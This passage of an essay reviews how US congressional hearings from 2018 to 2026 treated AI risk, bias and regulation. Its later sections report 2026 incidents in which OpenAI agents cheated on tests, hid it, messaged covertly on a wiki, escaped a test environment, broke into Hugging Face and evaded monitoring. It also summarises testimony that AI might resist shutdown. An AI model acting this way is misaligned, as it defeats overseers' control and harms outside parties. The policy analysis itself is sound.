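Brockman had also named three dangers of general AI: machines pursuing goals that their operators had specified wrongly, which researchers call misalignment; malicious people taking over systems; and an economy growing out of control. No member asked how a machine could come to pursue the wrong goal. Marc Veasey of Texas asked whether the "doomsday" scenarios deserved concern, and Brockman repeated that a system might not be built safely. Veasey then asked about malicious actors. Debbie Lesko of Arizona asked about Chinese espionage, and Weber got all three witnesses to agree that losing dominance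 in AI would put the United States in a bad position.

### How the reassurance has held up

In February 2018 Etzioni told Massie that a major breakthrough would be one system that could do many tasks without people retraining it for each, and that the field was "very far" from this. In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples in its instructions. The first GPT model already existed when Brockman testified, and he mentioned it in passing as a network that had learned by reading 7,000 books.

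OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, when researchers in San Diego had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a character. Khosrowshahi's estimate was therefore at least 13 years too long, while Etzioni was right that this test would be passed early.

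Whether human-level AI has arrived by December 2026 depends on the definition. General-purpose models now finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more and solve research problems that specialists had failed to solve, but they can't do most physical work. Someone who defines human-level AI as a machine that does everything a person can could still defend Etzioni's "decades", but not his other phrase, "effectively beyond the foreseeable future".

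Brockman was also wrong about how fast computation would grow. He expected it to keep growing at the same pace for five more years, which would have multiplied it by more than 100,000. Outside estimates suggest that the largest training run of 2023 used only about 100 times as much as the largest of 2017. His conclusion held up better than his forecast because it only required people to admit how little they knew.

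Members were not at fault for believing the February witnesses, since nobody on the panel disagreed. Comstock had less excuse for stating the timing as a fact in June, when her own witness disputed it, although GAO supported her. The weaker part of the far-future view was the inference that something far away required no action now. Brockman asked only that the government begin to measure progress, which would have cost little and been useful whether the timetable was short or long.

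### Buolamwini and Whittaker

Exactly a year later, on 26 June 2019, the full House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a hearing on AI's effects on society. Its chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, contrasted film robots with software that was already choosing job applicants and marking essays. She wanted ethics to be part of every stage of research (Anderson, 2019, *House Science Committee Explores the Ethical and Social Implications of AI*). The witnesses were Clark, Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT. Their testimony is in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

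Buolamwini had tested an Amazon face-analysis product and found error rates of 0 per cent for white men and 31 per cent for women of colour. A company can miss such a gap if it looks only at the average. In a test set of 1,000 faces, 100 might be of women with darker skin. If the software gets 31 of those wrong and everyone else right, its maker can truthfully advertise an accuracy of almost 97 per cent.

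Better data would fix part of this problem, but Whittaker argued that even a completely accurate system could do harm if an employer or police force used it to track people. Buolamwini made a similar point about pedestrian detection, which a car needs to avoid hitting people but an armed drone could use to target them. She also described Uber drivers who lost their accounts, with no way to appeal, when face-checking software failed to recognise them.

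Whittaker said the root cause was corporate power. Only a few companies had enough data and computers to build these systems, and they sold them to others under secret contracts, so people judged by the software might not know it existed. Trade secrecy also kept independent researchers from testing it. Buolamwini said an Amazon vice-president had made false statements to discredit her research. She asked Congress to address the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 anti-hacking law, because it criminalized some kinds of bias testing. Both women described harm from systems that their owners were entitled to run, which is the opposite of the outside-threat view.

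Members readily accepted the evidence on bias. Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon restated the point about data and said that a lack of diversity among the people building AI would affect its output. Members were more resistant to the argument about power. Jerry McNerney of California asked how companies could disclose their secrets without losing to China, and Whittaker answered that only auditors and researchers would need access. Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey asked what share of the workforce AI would affect. Clark said nobody had the data; Persons had told the committee much the same the year before.

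Don Beyer of Virginia asked what he called "the Skynet question", after the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Clark replied that AI would become more capable and that people would give it more autonomy, so the government should build institutions now to measure it. Beyer then asked Buolamwini whether Congress should worry about AI becoming conscious. She said this concern "sometimes misses the real-world issues of dumb AI", such as software that failed to detect children crossing a road. Beyer agreed that those harms mattered but still wanted to plan for sentience.

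The hostile-machine view shaped both sides of this exchange. Beyer tied the long-term danger to consciousness, and Buolamwini answered by talking about systems that work badly. Neither discussed the possibility that a very capable system could pursue the wrong goal without being conscious, although Clark had told the committee that many failures came from giving a system the wrong objective. Brad Sherman of California, who spoke last, looked further ahead, calling intelligence "the most explosive power in the universe" and putting the subject more than a decade away.

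### The error rates then and now

Buolamwini measured how often software misidentified a person's sex from a photograph. Amazon objected that this was a different task from matching a face to a name, which is what police use the software for. The tasks do differ, but a system that makes errors on some faces in one should also be tested on the other.

Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii in a 2018 study. The worst error rate for women with darker skin was 34.7 per cent, against at most 0.8 per cent for men with lighter skin. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test some months after the companies had seen the results, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent for Microsoft and from 34.7 to 17 per cent for IBM. Amazon, which the 2018 study had not covered, had an error rate of 31 per cent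 for the same group. Publishing the results seems to have led companies to improve their products faster than any hearing did.

In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, reported on 189 face-matching algorithms. Many of them wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or Black as when they were white, while a few showed little difference. The best algorithms in NIST's later tests fail to recognise the right person in well under 1 per cent of searches with good photographs. False match rates still vary between groups, and the size of the gap differs greatly between products. None of these rates can be compared directly with the 31 per cent. In 2022 Microsoft stopped offering the feature that guesses a person's sex.

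Even facial recognition software with a low error rate can lead to a wrongful arrest if officers do not check its matches properly. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his driver's licence photo to a blurred security image. Amazon stopped selling its own facial recognition software to police later that year, but Congress had passed no general law on the technology by the end of 2022.

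### The National AI Initiative Act of 2020

Johnson introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act in March 2020 with Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican. It became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress passed over President Trump's veto. The Act contains recognisable versions of several proposals from the hearings.

| Proposal | Who made it | Result in the Act |
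|---|---|---|
| More federal research money | Hurd and Kelly, and most witnesses | More than $6 billion authorised over five years |
| Standards and tests from NIST | Brockman and Clark | Adopted, with a voluntary framework for managing risk |
| Better evidence about jobs | Persons and Clark | A study by the National Academies |
| Research across disciplines | Whittaker, Clark and Li | Adopted, through new research institutes |
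| Compulsory impact assessments | Whittaker | Left out |
| Waiving trade secrecy for auditors | Whittaker | Left out |
| A 0.5 per cent tax on large technology companies | Buolamwini | Left out |
| Forecasts of progress towards general AI | Brockman | Left out |

The Act passes the test of law for measurement and research, and its link to the hearings is fairly strong because the chair who heard the 2019 witnesses wrote the bill. However, companies, universities and members of Congress who worried about China also already wanted more research money. Congress left out every proposal in the table that would have imposed a duty or a cost on a company.

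The Act defines AI as a machine-based system that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition covers a system with badly chosen objectives but poorly describes one that develops its own goals. The Act also created an advisory committee with a subcommittee on police use of AI, which could advise on issues including bias and facial recognition but could not give orders.

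NIST had two years to produce its framework and published it in January 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, exactly six years after Cruz's hearing.

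## 2023 and 2024: the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings

In May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT came out, a Senate judiciary subcommittee began a series of six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The first hearing, on 16 May, opened with a recording that sounded like Blumenthal. Software had imitated his voice from old speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words.

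Thirteen senators attended, four of them from outside the subcommittee. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor known for criticising current AI. Altman supported an agency that would grant and withdraw licences for the most powerful models. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Marcus wanted a safety review before a company released a product to 100 million people. Richard Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

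### The question about jobs

Before anyone testified, Senator Blumenthal said that the loss of huge numbers of jobs was perhaps the biggest nightmare. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that Blumenthal returned to job losses in the first round of questions. The senator read out a sentence in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then said to Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Blumenthal asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether Altman shared the concern about jobs.

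The sentence came from a February 2015 blog post in which Altman explained that a machine would not have to be evil to wipe people out. It might simply not care about them while it pursued some other goal. Altman was warning about extinction, but in his question Blumenthal treated the warning as one about employment. Members had tended to discuss machines in those terms since the automation hearings.

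Altman answered only the part about jobs. He expected a significant effect that was hard to predict, thought GPT-4 would automate some jobs entirely, and was optimistic about the new ones. He told senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and said people had a great deal of control over how they used it. This was a fair answer to anyone who imagined a conscious machine, but it also suggested that harm would depend on the user, which was the opposite of the warning in the blog post.

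Montgomery then described IBM's retraining programmes. Marcus thought that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps in 50 years. He was unsure whether the rules allowed it, but he added that Altman's worst fear was not employment, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond.

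The second answer was more serious but hardly more specific. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction or a machine pursuing its own goal. Blumenthal thanked the witnesses, hoped the rest of the industry would follow their example, and gave the floor to Hawley.

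Blumenthal did not restate the point, so the correction failed the first test. The subcommittee published a transcript but no findings, so the warning could not appear in a report. Congress did not create a licensing agency. Altman was at least as responsible for the failure as Blumenthal, who had phrased the suggestion as a guess and followed it with an open question. Marcus saw the mistake but could only ask Altman to correct it. Altman may have found it awkward to tell senators on television how a later version of the company's product might kill people. Two weeks later, Altman signed a public statement that did name the risk of extinction.

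### Other warnings in May

John Kennedy of Louisiana came closer to the subject. He asked the witnesses to assume that AI had a "berserk wing" whose members might, intentionally or not, use the technology to kill everyone, and asked what rules they would make. Altman proposed testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Altman was describing a danger from the model itself, whereas Kennedy had asked about the people using it. Kennedy asked for the details in writing, then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new agency and how much money he made.

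Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether AI could let a drone select its own target. Altman said he thought the country should not allow it. "Well, can it be done?" Graham asked, and Altman said, "Sure." Graham had one minute left and did not ask who would prevent it.

Near the end, Hawley listed the harms so far: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. Hawley asked whether anything was missing, then went on to another question. The list covered generative AI "even in its current form", so leaving out loss of control was not necessarily a mistake. But by then Marcus had pointed out that the hearing had hardly touched on long-term risk. Altman had agreed, but thought it appropriate to spend most of the time on current risks. Blumenthal, who had talked with Altman privately, accepted that the danger from more capable systems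 might be closer than many people realised. This departed from the view that the danger was far in the future, although Blumenthal did not explain what the danger was.

### Amodei, Bengio and Russell

The subcommittee met again on 25 July. Only five senators attended, but the witnesses explained extreme risk much more fully. They were Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the inventors of modern AI methods; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Their explanations appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), a separate transcript with the same main title as the earlier one.

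Amodei concentrated on misuse. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and this scarcity protects the public. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could supply the missing knowledge, and found that it could already supply some, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that it would supply all of it in two or three years.

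Unreliable AI advice can become dangerous quite suddenly as it improves. Suppose an attacker needs the AI's help with five steps and must get every one right. If the advice on each step is correct half the time, the attacker has about a 3 per cent chance of completing all five. If it is correct nine times in ten, the chance is 59 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Amodei could call the existing tools a weak sign of danger and still want tests in place by 2025 or 2026.

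In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. This fit Amodei's forecast, but both judgements came from the same company, and the decision did not show that anyone had used the model that way.

Bengio also warned of malicious users, as well as systems that developed harmful strategies without anyone intending it. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the central step from his written testimony, that a goal may imply that the AI must keep its ability to act, which is "equivalent to a survival objective". An AI with the goal of running a factory, for example, cannot do so after someone switches it off. A sufficiently capable system might therefore resist being switched off even if it felt no fear and nobody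 had told it to survive.

Bengio proposed that governments look at four things: who has access to a system, how well its behaviour matches people's intentions, how intelligent it is, and how much it can affect. Bengio estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely, which would reduce a 10 per cent risk to 0.1 per cent, but did not explain the calculation to the senators. Bengio also wanted research on defences, because some people would ignore any rules.

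Russell testified about control. In the written version, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he asks how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. One difficulty is that people may specify the wrong objective. Russell called this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Companies had trained social media algorithms to maximise clicks, and according to Russell the algorithms learned to do this by manipulating users and polarising societies. Checking the programs for bugs would not have revealed the problem, because they did what their designers had asked for.

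Russell said that with language models, "we don't even know what their objectives are". Developers train these models to imitate human writing, and people write in order to persuade, bargain, win arguments and protect themselves. A model may pick up some of those aims. Engineers can check an objective they wrote themselves for mistakes, but aims learned this way aren't written down anywhere. Russell wanted a mandatory kill switch for systems that broke into other computers or copied themselves, and a power to recall products that broke the rules. The threat of a recall would give companies a strong reason to find out how their products worked.

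### What the senators repeated

Blumenthal had read the written testimony and no longer confused extinction with unemployment, as he had in May. "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs," he said at the start of the hearing. Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Russell had all signed the statement about extinction on 30 May, and newspapers had covered it widely. The statement, its coverage and the new witnesses' testimony may therefore have influenced him more than Marcus's intervention did.

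Blumenthal also said that harm could come from "mistakes, not malign intention", which restates an important part of the evidence. He was less clear about the mechanism, describing a device that was "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off", whereas Bengio's point was that nobody would need to program this. Later Blumenthal imagined an AI that would "on its own" develop a pandemic virus, reject Joe Biden as president or poison Washington's water. These examples include loss of control but don't explain why it would happen, so a listener could easily return to the hostile-machine view and conclude that the AI had turned against people.

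The senator also overstated how soon superhuman AI might arrive, saying the witnesses all agreed it was perhaps only a couple of years away. Bengio replied that it might take a few years or a couple of decades. Five years earlier, in 2018, the chair of a House hearing had made the opposite mistake by saying AGI was decades away, which a witness disputed.

Hawley repeated none of this. Hawley's nightmare was two or three corporations controlling AI, and the senator questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which Amodei agreed was roughly 10 per cent. Hawley also asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips, and read out a report that workers in Kenya had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent and sexual material for ChatGPT. Here Hawley was raising a labour issue, not mistaking another warning for one, so this was not the jobs-first view.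 But no witness had come mainly to talk about corporate power, and Hawley's questions left less time for the witnesses' areas of expertise.

People who attended or watched the same hearing took away different things. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a surprising amount of attention to existential risk. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, a press release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, begins with election security. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, concentrates on large technology companies, supply chains and jobs moving abroad.

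### The insiders of September 2024

The next three hearings covered legislation, journalism and election deepfakes. At the sixth, on 17 September 2024, four former technology company insiders testified: Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board; William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

Saunders (2024) told the senators in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that companies were raising billions of dollars to build AGI, which OpenAI defined as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Toner said that people at the leading companies took this goal far more seriously than the public realised, and that success might at worst lead to human extinction. Neither witness had a product to sell, but their forecast was much the same as the one the senators had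 already heard from many company executives.

Saunders also testified about a more immediate problem, OpenAI's security. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) quotes Saunders as saying, "Security was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI." Saunders said that for long periods, weaknesses would have let hundreds of the company's engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. A House subcommittee had found in 1984 that authorised staff were the greatest threat to computers, and Saunders was describing the same weakness at a company whose models the government wanted to keep from foreign rivals.

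By this time Blumenthal had largely given up the view that AGI was far off. He told the hearing that it was no longer science fiction and that the latest predictions put it one to three years away, as Hendrix (2024) records in *Transcript*. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account from the university's technology policy centre, reports that the witnesses insisted it was not too late and Congress still had a choice.

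### Leach's study of the six hearings

The six hearings together had 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for assumptions that witnesses and senators shared. She listed each witness's affiliation, then marked passages of one to six lines, usually about three, grouped them into themes, and wrote notes on how each theme presented AI. This method can show that an idea was present and how people used it. Leach does not report how many passages fell under each theme, so the study can't show how much of the testimony each idea took up.

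Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and at one point puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen. But her appendix lists 21 people, and the number from industry depends on whom one includes.

| Who counts as industry in Leach's appendix | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Those listed only under the technology industry | 8 | 38% |
| Also those listed under industry and another field (Marcus, Bengio, Mitchell) | 11 | 52% |
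| Also those listed as formerly in industry (Toner, Saunders) | 13 | 62% |

Adding Harris, whose years at Meta the appendix leaves out, would make fourteen. None of these counts is ten, and only the wider ones give the industry a majority. Those wider counts also include Toner and Saunders, who had come to criticise the companies. Industry was the largest group at the hearings, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong.

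The first shared understanding, according to Leach, is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer but said current systems could not, and Leach argues that senators dropped the qualification when they repeated such claims. Blumenthal, for example, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Russell valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more but, as Leach points out, did not explain the number at the hearing. In an earlier book, Russell had derived a similar figure from the value of giving everyone in the world the living standard of a rich country. The figure is therefore an estimate of what success would be worth and doesn't measure how likely success is.

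The second is that AI is inevitable. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA said the genie was out of the bottle, and Cory Booker of New Jersey had used the same image. When Hawley asked about a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush and did not expect a pause either. Leach has good evidence that these senators had ruled out a pause.

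She goes too far in saying that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow development or limit the companies' power. Both supported licensing, and Altman agreed that an agency should be able to put a company out of business. Not all the other witnesses treated AI as unstoppable. Bengio told the senators that governments could stop companies from releasing more large models for anyone to copy, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, urged them at the third hearing to resist the idea that AI was inevitable.

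Leach calls the third understanding AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building a technology that promotes American values and must stay ahead of China. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, warned against a Chinese model of regulation, and Chris Coons of Delaware wanted AI that strengthened "open markets, open societies, and democracy". These examples fit, but Leach also quotes Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota on an "American way of putting things in place" and connects the phrase to a hands-off approach. In the transcript, Klobuchar is asking for guardrails so that the United States does not simply leave rule-making to other countries, which shows that national pride can also support regulation.

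### Are warnings of extreme risk themselves a misconception?

Leach argues that talk of what AI will do one day distracts senators from what it does now. Data centres use large amounts of energy and water, criminals use AI to defraud older people, and biased software makes decisions about people's lives. Leach mainly criticises promised benefits, but her argument also applies to warnings. She draws on the linguist Emily Bender, who has described language models as "stochastic parrots", programs that string together likely words without understanding them. If Bender is right, a company that warns senators its next model may take over the world is also advertising that model. Frightened senators might then write licensing rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow, a danger Marcus raised in May.

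People who warn of loss of control reply that a system can do damage without understanding anything in the human sense, as long as it is good at reaching a goal that nobody wanted. They can also point out that Bengio and Russell asked for restrictions that would have cost the companies a lot of money. According to Wasil and Durgin, Representative Don Beyer, who had asked about conscious machines at a 2019 hearing, argued that Congress should not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. His argument supports spending something on the risk but does not establish how much.

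The two sides disagree partly about whether attention to one kind of harm takes it away from the other. There is little sign that discussion of extinction crowded out present harms in these hearings. Two of the six dealt with journalism and election deepfakes, and in May senators asked repeatedly about elections, privacy, children and copyright, while long-term risk got a few minutes. Leach has a stronger case on the environment. In May Marcus mentioned the "huge climate impact" of training separate models for every country, and no senator asked about it. Both kinds of harm can also share a remedy. Amodei told the July hearing that a system of compulsory tests could begin with misinformation and later add biological weapons and self-copying.

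They also disagree about what the technology can do. Leach calls the promised capabilities speculative, and in 2023 they were, as Altman said at the time. But Leach also endorses Bender's view that the technology will never live up to the hype, and says that models copy existing knowledge instead of producing it. That last claim was already doubtful when she wrote, and by the end of 2026 it was wrong about mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Claude could not have copied the proof, because nobody had written one before. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step,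 and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Progress in medicine has been more modest. Blumenthal had mentioned screening X-rays, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. AI has not cured cancer or stopped climate change, and neither result settles Leach's questions about who will profit from the technology and who will bear its costs.

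AI models can now make discoveries, so it is no longer reasonable to dismiss the risk of losing control of AI by saying that models can only repeat their training data. These discoveries do not prove that people will lose control. Qualified researchers still disagree about how likely that is, so a senator who took either side did not hold a misconception.

### The Insight Forums and the roadmap

While Blumenthal and Hawley held public hearings, Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate majority leader, organised nine private meetings called AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Altman attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders, and more than 150 people took part in all. One of the last forums was about alignment and "doomsday scenarios". The organisers kept the press out, and Hawley objected to closing such meetings to the public.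 Senators may ask more basic questions in private than on television, so the forums could have corrected mistakes that the hearings did not, but nobody outside the room can check this without transcripts.

In May 2024, Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young published a roadmap for AI policy. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left most of the rules to the committees. According to Wasil and Durgin, the senators noted that experts did not agree on what AGI was. They encouraged the committees to define it, assess its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then develop a policy. The roadmap treated AGI as a policy matter rather than science fiction, but it did not adopt the explanations that Bengio and Russell had given. Congress had responded similarly in 1985, when it ordered a study after David Parnas warned about missile defence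 software.

Senators accepted the risk of misuse more readily. A month before the roadmap, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King had published a framework for extreme risks. It covered the possibility that foreign adversaries, terrorists and other "bad actors" might use AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. This was close to Amodei's testimony and resembled threats that Congress already knew how to discuss. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that some senators took these risks seriously but not how many did.

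Blumenthal and Hawley went further than the roadmap. In September 2023 they proposed a licensing body for the most capable models and for high-risk uses, along with a right to sue AI companies for harm. They had also introduced a bill to make clear that the law protecting websites from lawsuits over their users' posts did not cover generative AI. Congress passed neither. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025 without passing a general law on AI, and President Trump revoked Biden's order later that month.

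## 2025 and 2026: China, rogue AI agents and superintelligence

Republicans controlled both chambers of the 119th Congress, which opened in January 2025, and many committees treated AI as a contest with China. *Hearings*, an unofficial and incomplete list covering March 2025 to May 2026, includes "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party" and "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The House education committee and its subcommittees held six sessions called "Building an AI-Ready America", mostly about training and work. No title on the list mentions losing control of an AI system.

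In May 2025 a House judiciary subcommittee discussed trade secrets and the "Global AI Arms Race". Jensen (2025) published testimony on the subject as *Protecting Our Edge*. That September Ted Budd of North Carolina chaired a Senate hearing on the president's AI plan. The Senate Commerce Committee published the hearing as *AI've Got a Plan* (2025). According to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*, the hearing included a warning against "needless overregulation".

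Concern about China as a rival, like the concern about Japan in 1983, had a sound basis. On 17 December 2025, House Homeland Security subcommittees heard that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's model Claude to spy on about 30 targets. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* describes the operation as largely autonomous, but the model was still working for the people who had started it.

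Members raised a different danger in June 2025, at the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*, a film in which machines have enslaved humanity. He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe", and announced a bill requiring artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values. Although the clip suggests that the danger is hostile machines, the bill was about a system's goals, whether or not the system was hostile.

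*Washington is waking up to AGI*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, also quotes Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, who called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face". Superintelligence means AI that is better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Tokuda asked whether authoritarian states or the United States might lose control of their own systems. Transformer chose the most striking remarks, so its report does not show how many members agreed.

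Tokuda's question separated two claims that other members often conflated: that a rival may use AI against the United States, and that any developer, including an American company, may lose control of its own system. These risks need different remedies. A company can make spying harder by checking its customers and closing suspicious accounts, but that does nothing about an agent the company has started in its own laboratory.

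### April to June 2026

On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing, on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article that Representative Min's office posted, describes a wide range of worries. James Walkinshaw of Virginia asked about federal workers who might be giving sensitive data to chatbots, and William Timmons of South Carolina asked about pornographic images of real people. John McGuire of Virginia feared that a model might act against its operators' wishes by stopping American forces from using lethal force it judged immoral.

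Eli Crane of Arizona, a former Navy SEAL, asked whether any of the panelists believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government to fund serious research on AI safety. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who had also testified to the China committee, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security concerns.

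Crane had asked a clear question about extinction without mentioning conscious machines or jobs. The article reports no explanation of how extinction might happen, so Crane may have heard only a range of opinions. Maxwell Frost of Florida doubted that Congress would act at all, and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire".

Two hearings in June returned to more familiar subjects. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) covers the first, held on 4 June, where witnesses on AI and cybersecurity included a Google executive and the head of an industry group. The warnings in *AI cyber risks, China concerns dominate US hearing* (New Kerala, 2026) are about criminals and hostile states with new tools. A week later the Senate Banking Committee held "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and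 American Dominance". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute (2026) testified that the industry endangered the economy and the public whether or not AI investment was a bubble.

By then OpenAI's agents were already using a German-language wiki without permission to exchange messages. The public learned of this only in September, as Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*. Members who spoke only of criminals and foreign states in June could not have known this, so they deserve mild criticism at most.

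### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share code. OpenAI had been testing how good the models were at cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and intended them to stay inside a closed test environment, but they got out.

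Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

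Witnesses treated this as evidence of misalignment because no foreign government or criminal was directing the agents, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the senators that the agents knew their actions were outside the assigned task and went ahead anyway. The agents' attempts at concealment also make a misunderstanding less likely, since an agent that believes it has permission has little reason to hide its actions.

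None of this requires malice or consciousness. If a company trains agents to get high scores, the agents may learn to get them in ways nobody wanted, much like the social media algorithms that Stuart Russell described to senators in 2023.

According to Kokotajlo, the agents had been through some alignment training, and their results on alignment tests looked reasonable. A test could have missed the problem by covering too few agents. About 7 per cent of the agents took part in the break-in, according to Painter. If each agent had independently had a 7 per cent chance of taking part, a tester watching ten agents would have had a 48 per cent chance of seeing none of them do it. The real agents were in contact with each other, so testing them one at a time might have revealed even less.

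People at OpenAI also made mistakes. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley called the company "reckless" for not taking stronger action after its researchers noticed what the agents were doing. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) urged the government to look for systemic failures. In July, OpenAI seems to have had both a misaligned system and poor safeguards.

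Some people quickly lumped the incident together with other dangers. At a telecommunications hearing the following week, Maria Cantwell of Washington described how a model had broken out and attacked Hugging Face. In her next sentence she turned to AI that can design biological weapons, and soon afterwards she said, "But we still need to compete" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Each statement is defensible, but a listener could easily think the incident was another example of an enemy using AI.

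In a letter to Congress, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) similarly argued that the incident was not isolated, because attackers had used Claude in a cyber campaign the year before. That campaign shows that AI can help attackers, but it is not a second case of a company losing control of its agents. The group could have found better examples, since Moody counts three major incidents in which agents escaped their test environments.

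### Letters and a private briefing

In September Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about new evidence that the agents had tried to evade the company's safeguards and monitoring more widely than it had disclosed. Hawley opened an investigation and sent Altman 16 questions. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) linked these inquiries to growing concern in Washington that AI might escape human control.

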